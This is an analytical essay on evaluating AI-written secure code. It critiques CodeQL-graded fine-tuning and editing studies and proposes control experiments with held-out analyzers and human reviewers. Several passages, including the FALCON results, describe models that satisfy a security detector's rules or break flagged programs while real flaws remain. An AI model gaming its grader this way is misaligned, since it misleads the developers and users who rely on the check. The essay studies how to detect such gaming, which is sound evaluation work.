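Fine-tuning eliminated SQL injection and unsafe deserialization from all four models' code. Go had the largest relative security gain but also lost the most functionality. GPT-6 Sol, a language model, wrote the functional tests, and the team reports the share of tests passed instead of the share of working programs. A broken program may fail only some of its tests, so the 15-point drop in Go's pass rate could reflect failures in many more than 15% of the programs.

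The team also weighted each weakness by its severity:

improvement = (S_before − S_after) ÷ S_before

S is the sum of the severity scores of all weaknesses found. CodeQL assigns these scores based only on the type of weakness, with 9.8 for command injection and 5.4 for an error message that reveals internal information. A model that replaced every command injection with a revealing error message would improve by 45%, even though every program still had a weakness. The fine-tuned models improved by 76–83% on this measure, while the number of programs with a weakness fell by 63–68%.

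Much of this improvement didn't require training. When the models wrote their own security instructions and followed them, the number of programs with a weakness fell by 45% on average, compared with 65% for fine-tuning. This fits the elicitation explanation, since the instructions contained only information the models already had.

### Five layers of checking

The first version of the paper, from May 2026, relied on three checks, and the December version added two more:

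1. CodeQL scanned every program.
2. A custom script searched the Go programs for path traversal, weak hashing and unsafe deserialization, because CodeQL had missed some cases. It used regular expressions.
3. The first author inspected every program for false alarms and missed weaknesses.
4. Semgrep provided a second opinion on CodeQL's findings.
5. Two PhD students from outside the team inspected a sample of 96 programs.

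The overlap between Semgrep's and CodeQL's findings was 0.67, so about a third of the findings did not match. The outside reviewers agreed more closely, with initial scores of 0.94 and 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement. They settled the remaining disagreements by discussion. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues don't report how often the script or the first author's inspection changed a CodeQL verdict.

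The published gain was calculated from the first three checks. The team did not recalculate it with Semgrep or with the outside reviewers' verdicts, so the paper can't show whether it holds under either. A Semgrep rescan might not have settled the question, because the overlap alone could explain a fall of about two thirds, roughly as much as fine-tuning cut the number of programs with a weakness. The human sample is too small to measure the gain, because it covers the original models, three prompting methods and fine-tuning, and an even split would leave only about 19 fine-tuned programs.

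The custom script comes closest to a held-out grader, because the team used CodeQL to verify the training examples. The script ran on the Go programs, where the number with a weakness fell by 87%. But the team doesn't report the script's findings separately from CodeQL's, and the same people wrote the script and the secure examples.

### Errors that the inspection left in place

The first author's inspection was supposed to correct CodeQL's mistakes, but some of the paper's own examples still seem to contain them. One is a Java program by o4-mini that removes an email address from a mailing list. In shortened form:

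```java
PreparedStatement stmt = conn.prepareStatement(
    "DELETE FROM subscribers WHERE email = ?");
stmt.setString(1, email);
```

This query is already parameterized, but the team marks the last line as improper input validation (CWE-20) because it passes user data to an external library. Such findings made up 43% of the total in Java and 44% in JavaScript. Some may be real flaws, but a model that writes secure database code will keep triggering the alert. This could partly explain why fine-tuning helped least in these two languages.

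The same program contains the line `String password = "dbpassword";`, which the team counts as a hard-coded password. The string is a placeholder, so it doesn't give an attacker a working password, although a developer might later replace it with the real one.

The inspection also seems to have missed a flaw in a Go program by DeepSeek R1, which lets users upload a PDF:

```go
file, header, err := r.FormFile("pdf")
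filePath := filepath.Join("./uploads", header.Filename)
out, err := os.Create(filePath)
```

The program then saves the file without checking that it is a PDF. The scenario was designed to test for this weakness (CWE-434), but the team lists only path traversal. It found no case of CWE-434 in the code the original models wrote for this scenario. The path traversal finding may be a false alarm, because Go's standard library has removed directory names from uploaded file names since version 1.17.

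### New code with familiar weaknesses

To check whether the models had only memorized the training scenarios, the team wrote three new ones, on path traversal, SQL injection and badly protected credentials. It defined a generalization gap:

gap = improvement on the original scenarios − improvement on the new ones

A positive gap means that fine-tuning helped less on the new code. The paper gives these examples, in percent:

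| Model and language | Measure | Original scenarios | New scenarios | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Python | Severity | 74 | 83 | −9 |
| DeepSeek R1, Java | Severity | 79 | 61 | +18 |
| DeepSeek R1, Java | Number of weaknesses | 53 | 58 | −5 |
| o4-mini, JavaScript | Number of weaknesses | 22 | 57 | −35 |

Transfer was weakest for DeepSeek R1 in Java, where the severity improvement fell by 18 points. The model removed a slightly larger share of the weaknesses in the new scenarios, so the ones it left must have been more severe on average. With only three scenarios, the gap of −35 for o4-mini may reflect new scenarios whose weaknesses were easier to remove. It is unlikely to mean that fine-tuning works better on unfamiliar code.

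The models still improved on the new code, so they had learned more than the 54 completions. But all three weakness types were in the training data, and the new scenarios were variations on the old ones. A model that had learned only CodeQL's rule for SQL injection could pass this test by applying the rule to new programs.

### Model editing under two analyzers

The second study, *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation*, tested SafeEdit with two analyzers and a small manual check. SafeEdit first adjusts a small set of weights so that the model continues vulnerable-looking code with the secure version. It then trains the whole model on ordinary programming tasks to repair the damage, minimizing

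L = L_code + μ · ‖θ − θₑ‖²

L_code is the usual loss for imitating the example programs, θ is the edited weights during this training, and θₑ is their values just after the edit. The second term discourages training from undoing the edit, and μ sets the strength of that term.

The secure examples are 710 of SVEN's hand-picked pairs, so SafeEdit, like SVEN, has no training analyzer.

Its main tests use 41 CodeQL rules, 17 for the weakness types in the training data and 24 for other types. The team also tested on CodeGuard+, a benchmark by Fu and colleagues that counts a program as secure only if neither CodeQL nor a second analyzer, SonarQube, flags it. The table shows averages across eight models, and the CodeQL figures are for the most random of three sampling settings.

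| Test | Original models | SafeEdit |
|---|---|---|
| Secure by CodeQL, trained types | 69.1% | 75.1% |
| Secure by CodeQL and SonarQube, CodeGuard+ | 59.3% | 63.9% |
| Correct-and-secure rate, CodeGuard+ | 44.3% | 50.3% |

The gain was 6.0 points under CodeQL alone and 4.6 under the stricter combination of CodeQL and SonarQube. The models also wrote more working programs, so deleted code is unlikely to explain the gain. But the combined result would improve even if SafeEdit had removed only CodeQL's alerts, and the team doesn't report SonarQube's alerts separately. The tasks also differ, with CodeGuard+ covering 34 CWEs and the first test covering nine.

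### Forty programs checked by hand

The team then inspected 40 programs, half of which CodeQL had flagged. CodeQL had classified 37 correctly. It had flagged one secure program and missed two vulnerable ones, which gives a precision of 95% (19 of 20) and a recall of 90.5% (19 of 21).

That recall applies only to a sample in which CodeQL flagged half the programs. SafeEdit's models passed CodeQL about 75% of the time, so CodeQL would pass about 750 of every 1,000 programs. If 10% of those were vulnerable, as in the sample, it would miss 75 vulnerable programs. It would correctly flag about 238 of the other 250, so its recall would be about 76%. The 10% figure is also uncertain because it comes from two misses among 20 programs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 32%.

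CodeQL still did much better here than in the 1,080-sample labelling study or the 42-program check of SVEN's code. One likely reason is that earlier researchers had matched the rules to these tasks and reported two errors, which GitHub then fixed.

The check doesn't separate SafeEdit's programs from those of the original models. The six-point gain would disappear if, among the programs that CodeQL passes, 10% of the original models' and 17% of SafeEdit's were vulnerable. A sample of 20 passed programs has far too few to detect such a small difference.

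### What reviewers can judge, and what can mislead them

Reviewers can work out what a particular program will do. In a simplified version of the false alarm, the program writes a number between 0 and 1 with two decimal places into a 100-character buffer. CodeQL warned of an overflow, but the text is only four characters long. In one of the misses, the program requests memory and uses it without checking that the request succeeded.

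Human reviewers can also consider what the program is for. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote a Go server with a function that requires users to log in, but didn't apply it to the page of secret settings. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues list this as the only missing authentication check they found in the original models' code. In the Java mailing-list program, the code shown doesn't check whether the person making the request owns the email address. Whether that is a flaw depends on how the rest of the site works.

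Human review would have been useful for Chae, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Insecure Coding Habits Die Hard*, who used CodeQL both to select their training programs and to grade the results. They repaired C programs automatically and trained models on the 33,975 that CodeQL then passed. One of their repairs adds this line after a request for memory:

```c
if (ptr == NULL) return;
```

Returning early avoids a crash, but it can leave other memory that the function has already reserved unreleased. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that CodeQL can't confirm that a repair works or that it adds no new defect. For StarCoder2-3B, the number of programs that compiled and passed CodeQL rose from 20 to 36 of 68. However, the number that compiled at all rose from 32 to 51, which would account for about 12 of the 16 extra programs even if the compiled code were no safer.

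Reviewers can also repeat an analyzer's mistakes. Someone who knows that CodeQL passed a program has less reason to search it for flaws. SafeEdit selected its 40 programs based on CodeQL's results and doesn't report whether the reviewers knew those results.

Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues explained their method to the outside reviewers and showed them examples from the dataset before the review began. This preparation makes the verdicts more consistent, but it also passes on the first author's errors. If reviewers learn from the examples to count a parameterized query as improper input validation, they will agree with the first author, which will raise the agreement score.

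Restricting the review to one CWE has a similar effect. It probably helped the reviewers in the 1,080-sample study agree so closely. But if a model learns to clean the file name in the Go upload program and still lets the program accept any type of file, a reviewer who checks only for path traversal would call the program secure. If the CWEs under review are also the ones the training analyzer covers, the review can't show whether other flaws became rarer or more common.

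## A test that separates general habits from learned rules

Researchers could separate general habits from learned rules by training three models from the same starting point on the same coding tasks. One model would get its security signal from analyzer A, another from analyzer B, and the third, the control, would get none. Researchers would then evaluate new programs from all three models using both analyzers, exploit tests and human reviewers. No published study does all of this, though one from October 2026 comes close.

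### Why stricter grading is not enough

Critics of single-analyzer grading mostly ask for more graders. Tessa and colleagues describe a program generated by SVEN that rebuilds an object from a login token with Python's `cPickle.loads`, which lets an attacker run code. Bandit and GPT-4o flagged it, but CodeQL did not because it failed to track the data through an error-handling block. For high-stakes uses, they suggest accepting only code that passes analyzers, language-model judges and tests.

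The same group applied a similar standard in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026). CodeQL rated 54.6% of SafeCoder's programs secure, but only 10.2% passed every analyzer and the functional tests. For SVEN, the figures were 66.3% and 7.0%. Broken code probably explains much of the drop, since 37–60% of outputs didn't work. A false alarm from any one analyzer also fails a program. If three analyzers each wrongly flagged a random 10% of secure programs, only 73% of those programs would pass all three.

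A combined verdict also doesn't show which analyzer's alerts fell. In *LLM-CSEC* (2025), ten models wrote C and C++ programs, once when prompted to act as an ordinary assistant and once as a security-minded one. With the security-minded prompt, CodeQL found 29 types of weakness instead of 37, but another analyzer, Snyk Code, found 12 instead of 10.

Even a benchmark's own analyzer can be unreliable. Peng and colleagues rechecked 1,916 samples that the analyzer in Bhatt and colleagues' benchmark had flagged as vulnerable. The analyzer flagged only 562 of them again, largely because the samples were incomplete code.

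### Three models and four graders

The control should differ from the other models only in the security signal. The control's reward in reinforcement learning comes from functional tests alone. If the developers filter training examples, they discard the same number at random for the control.

Yao and colleagues' SQL experiment shows why the choice of baseline matters. Including the detector in the reward adds 94.1 points to the share of clean programs compared with training on unit tests alone. Comparing with the original model instead makes the gain seem to be 11.8 points.

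The table shows how the number of flaws each grader finds should change, relative to the control.

| Weakness types and grader | Trained with A, learned A's rules | Trained with B, learned B's rules | Either model, learned general habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained types, A | Large fall | Fall only where the rules overlap | Fall |
| Trained types, B | Fall only where the rules overlap | Large fall | Fall |
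| Trained types, exploit tests | Fall only in flaws A detects | Fall only in flaws B detects | Fall, including flaws the training analyzer misses |
| Trained types, reviewers | Fall only in flaws A detects | Fall only in flaws B detects | Fall, including flaws the training analyzer misses |
| Held-out types, all four graders | No change | No change | Fall |

Real models may fall in between, for example by improving in A's blind spot on the trained types but not on the held-out ones.

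The model trained with B shows how far B's findings can fall when a model trains on them directly. Suppose the control writes 50 programs that B flags and A misses, the model trained with A writes 25, and the model trained with B writes 5. Training with A then removes 25 of these programs, or 56% of the 45 that training with B removes. Without the B-trained model, we couldn't tell whether the remaining 25 were hard to fix or just outside A's rules.

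The graders are unlikely to duplicate one another's findings. *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (2026) lists 75 confirmed flaws in six web applications. Of these, 28 were found only by static analysis, 24 only by attacks on the running applications, and 11 only by manual testing. The other 12 were found by more than one method.

A fourth model could test the elicitation explanation. It would train on the same tasks with instructions to look for weaknesses, but without an analyzer. If it improved as much as the model trained with A, A's verdicts would have added little.

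### Counting flaws in the blind spot

The most informative number is the change in flaws that A can't detect:

effect = (T_after − T_before) − (C_after − C_before)

T is the share of the A-trained model's working programs that contain a flaw A misses, and C is the same share for the control. If T falls from 30% to 20% while C rises from 30% to 32%, the effect is −10 − 2 = −12 points. Both models start from the same checkpoint, so T and C start out equal and the effect equals T_after − C_after.

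The share of programs with a flaw that A misses has to be measured across all working programs, including those that A flags. Suppose a model writes 1,000 working programs. A flags 200, and 100 of those also contain a flaw that A misses. Of the 800 unflagged programs, 200 (25%) are vulnerable. Training then clears every alert and changes nothing else, so all 1,000 programs are unflagged and 300 (30%) are vulnerable. The number of programs with a flaw that A misses is still 300, but the higher rate among unflagged programs makes it look as if training worsened the blind spot.

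### When training changes which programs work

Counting only working programs prevents a model from improving its score by deleting code, but it creates a selection problem because training can change which programs work. For example, Lunghi and colleagues' Steering method removed most of Semgrep's alerts for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on BaxBench, but mainly by breaking the flagged programs.

Such losses can look like better security. Suppose the control solves 500 easy tasks and 300 hard ones, with a blind-spot flaw in 10% of the easy solutions and 50% of the hard ones. It writes 200 flawed programs out of 800, or 25%. The trained model has the same flaw rates and solves the same 500 easy tasks, but only 70 hard ones. It writes 85 flawed programs out of 570, or 15%, even though it has learned nothing about security.

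Researchers can correct for this by comparing the models only on tasks that both solve. On those 570 tasks, the control would also have about 85 flawed programs, so the apparent gain disappears. If each model writes several programs per task, researchers can calculate each model's flaw rate on each task and give every task the same weight for both models.

Some bias can remain, because on a given task training may break insecure attempts more often than secure ones. Researchers can put bounds on this bias. Suppose the control has 800 working programs, 200 of them flawed, and the trained model has 720, of which 108 (15%) are flawed. Assume that training broke some working programs but fixed no failing ones. If all 80 lost programs were flawed in the control, the control's flaw rate on the remaining 720 is 120 ÷ 720, or 16.7%, and training helped by only 1.7 points. If all 80 were secure, that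 rate is 200 ÷ 720, or 27.8%, and training helped by 12.8 points. Labour economists use the same kind of bounds when a job-training scheme changes who is employed.

By this calculation, losing about 12% of the working programs could explain an entire fall from 25% to 15%. With PromSec, GPT-3.5 failed 38% of the BigCodeBench tasks it had solved without it.

### Choosing weakness types to hold out

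A new CWE number doesn't guarantee a new kind of mistake. MITRE's *CWE Mapping Guidance* describes four levels of weakness, from abstract pillars through classes and bases to specific variants. A model trained on one variant and tested on a closely related one may need only the same fix. Shi and Zhang found that RESCUE improved results by 3.9 points on types missing from its knowledge base, and they attribute this partly to similar patterns, such as those shared by different buffer overflows. *SEEK* (2026) describes a method that uses this similarity deliberately, retrieving examples of neighbouring weaknesses when it has none of the weakness in question.

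In *SecureVibe*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a coding agent with feedback from functional and security tests, then tested it on CWEs missing from its training. On these CWEs, the share of solutions that were both correct and secure rose by 11.5 points on one benchmark and 7.1 on BaxBench. But some of the missing CWEs may be closely related to trained ones, and part of the gain may come from the agent writing more working code.

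It is safer to hold out whole branches of the catalogue. MITRE's *Weaknesses for Simplified Mapping of Published Vulnerabilities* arranges the most common types in only two levels, which makes the branches easier to separate. Three complications remain:

- A weakness can belong to several branches. Risk Based Prioritization, an unofficial guide, shows two routes from CWE-942 up to CWE-284. If any route leads to a held-out branch, the weakness shouldn't be in the training set.
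- One weakness can cause another. MITRE gives the example of an integer overflow that makes a program reserve too little memory, which leads to a buffer overflow. Both should be on the same side of the split.
- Labels can be wrong or incomplete, as with the overlapping families in *SecPI*. Researchers should also run the training analyzer on the held-out tasks and remove any training task that triggers the same rules.

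Flaws that neither analyzer detects are especially good test cases, because learned rules can't explain an improvement on them. Integer overflows in memory calculations are one candidate. Blain and Noiseux report that Semgrep, Bandit and three C analyzers together missed 88 of 90 formally proved flaws and flagged the other two for a different reason. The untrained model must also make these mistakes often enough to leave room for improvement.

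### Measuring overlap between analyzers

Before calling B held-out, researchers should run A and B on the untrained model's programs and match their alerts by location and weakness type. The important number is how many real flaws B finds that A misses.

A second analyzer may catch no flaws that the training analyzer misses. In *SecDrift* (2026), Bandit and Semgrep scanned the same AI-written Python programs. Bandit flagged 515 of them, and Semgrep flagged 363 of those and no others. If a model had trained with Bandit, rescanning these programs with Semgrep would add no information. If it had trained with Semgrep, the 152 programs that only Bandit flagged would be informative, provided that Bandit's extra alerts were correct.

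Training with CodeQL and grading with Semgrep would likewise be a much better test than the reverse. Among the GPT-4o programs in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Semgrep caught about 101 vulnerable programs that CodeQL missed, while CodeQL caught about 17 that Semgrep missed.

Published rule lists can't replace this measurement. *Bringing Order Amidst Chaos* (2025) compared eight analyzers and found that, in total, they detected fewer than half of the CWEs they were expected to cover.

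### Sampling programs for review

Exploit tests can run on every program, but reviewers can read only a sample. In a stratified review, they draw separate random samples from the programs A flags and those it doesn't, then weight the results by the size of each group:

share with a flaw A misses = W_f · p_f + W_u · p_u

W_f and W_u are the shares of working programs that A flags and doesn't flag, and p_f and p_u are the flaw rates the reviewers find in the two samples. In the 1,000-program example above, reviewers who read 100 flagged and 200 unflagged programs would find about 50 blind-spot flaws in each sample. The weighted estimate gives the correct rate, 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 25% = 30%, while pooling the two samples without weights would give 33%. About 86% of the weighted estimate's sampling variance comes from the unflagged group, so any extra reviewing time should go to that group.

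Programs that only B flags deserve a separate group, because they are rare and a simple random sample might contain very few.

Reviewers should see the programs in random order, without knowing which model wrote them or what the analyzers reported, and should look for any flaw instead of one target CWE. The same people should review all three models' code. Lunghi and colleagues' two reviewers differed mainly in strictness, with one rating 30 of 50 programs secure and the other 17. If each had reviewed a different model's code, their difference in strictness would have looked like a 26-percentage-point difference in security.

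### How many programs the test needs

Suppose 25% of the control's unflagged programs are vulnerable and researchers want to detect a fall to 15%. The number of programs needed from each model is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. With p₁ = 0.25 and p₂ = 0.15, n is 7.84 × 0.315 ÷ 0.01, or about 250. n counts only working programs that A doesn't flag, so if 70% of programs work and A passes 80% of those, each model has to write about 450 programs.

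Reviewers' mistakes raise the number of programs needed. If reviewers catch 80% of vulnerable programs and wrongly reject 10% of secure ones, true vulnerability rates of 25% and 15% will appear as 27.5% and 20.5%. Detecting this smaller difference takes about 580 programs per model. Detecting changes in rare flaws also requires larger samples. A drop in B-only findings from 5% to 2.5% of working programs takes about 900 programs per model to detect, although scanning that many with analyzers takes little effort.

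These figures assume independent programs, but a model often repeats a mistake when it answers the same prompt several times. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the usual correction, which multiplies the sample size by

1 + (m − 1) · ρ

Here m is the number of programs per prompt, and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). The table applies this to the 250 programs.

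| Programs per prompt | Total if ρ = 0.2 | Total if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 250 |
| 5 | 450 (90 prompts) | 750 (150 prompts) |
| 10 | 700 (70 prompts) | 1,375 (138 prompts) |

More samples per prompt can't make up for too few prompts. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) points out that, for repeated ratings, one item can never provide more information than 1/ρ independent observations. With ρ = 0.5, a prompt provides at most as much information as two independent programs, so the test needs at least 125 prompts. CWEval has 119, and not every program will work and pass A.

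Nobody seems to have published ρ for vulnerabilities in programs generated from the same prompt, and a small pilot may not be enough to estimate it. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) cites simulations from medical trials in which pilots were usually too small to estimate this correlation well. Generating only one program from each of many prompts avoids the problem. Giving every model the same prompts also helps, because differences in prompt difficulty largely cancel when researchers compare the models prompt by prompt.

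The evidence for a general claim about new weakness types also depends on how many types are tested. Mistral-7B's changes had a standard deviation of about 28 points across the types missing from SafeCoder's training. With that much variation, a test needs about 60 held-out types to detect an average improvement of 10 points. *DeepGuard* (2026) tested only four, with 12 tasks.

### The closest published experiment

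Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, trained two Qwen2.5-Coder models with six different security rewards. One came from REAL's static detector and another from SecCodePRM, a language model trained to score code security. The third came from their own system, FALCON, which has a language model write attack scripts, then runs them against the program and checks the results for signs of a successful attack. The other three rewards each combined two of these.

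All six versions used the same 655 training tasks, functional reward and settings, with three training runs each. The benchmark's unit and safety tests then graded them on 164 new tasks. The table shows how often each version's code was both correct and secure.

| Security reward | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| REAL's detector | 38.8 | 57.1 |
| SecCodePRM | 29.5 | 54.5 |
| REAL's detector and SecCodePRM | 38.0 | 56.9 |
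| FALCON | 49.3 | 68.7 |
| FALCON and REAL's detector | 57.3 | 70.9 |
| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 52.0 | 77.3 |

When the smaller model was trained with REAL's detector or SecCodePRM alone, its reward kept rising but its correct-and-secure rate eventually declined. This fits the learned-rules hypothesis if the model increasingly satisfied the detector without fixing real flaws. Combining the two imperfect detectors didn't help, but adding FALCON to either one did.

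The experiment has no control trained on unit tests alone, so it can't show whether REAL's detector improved security. The correct-and-secure rate also combines security with function, so a model could score lower just because it wrote fewer working programs. Part of FALCON's advantage may come from the grading, since its reward and the safety tests both run the code. Le and colleagues don't report grading the FALCON-trained models with REAL's detector, and don't hold out any weakness types.

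In a separate experiment, the researchers had GPT-5.4-mini revise its CWEval programs over five rounds, with feedback from one source at a time. They compared the gain measured by each source with the gain in the share of programs that passed CWEval's hidden tests for both correctness and security.

| Feedback | Reported gain | Gain under hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | 33.3 | 25.2 |
| CodeQL | 5.0 | 6.7 |
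| Language model reading the code | 16.0 | 0.0 |
| Tests written by a language model | 11.8 | −1.7 |

The small gain from CodeQL feedback also appeared in independent tests, even though CodeQL detected only 33.6% of insecure CWEval programs in another part of the study. But the gain was 6.7 points, or eight of 119 tasks, and some of it may come from the extra attempts, since no version of the model revised its code without feedback for comparison. The model's weights also never changed, so the result doesn't show what a model would learn from training on CodeQL's findings.
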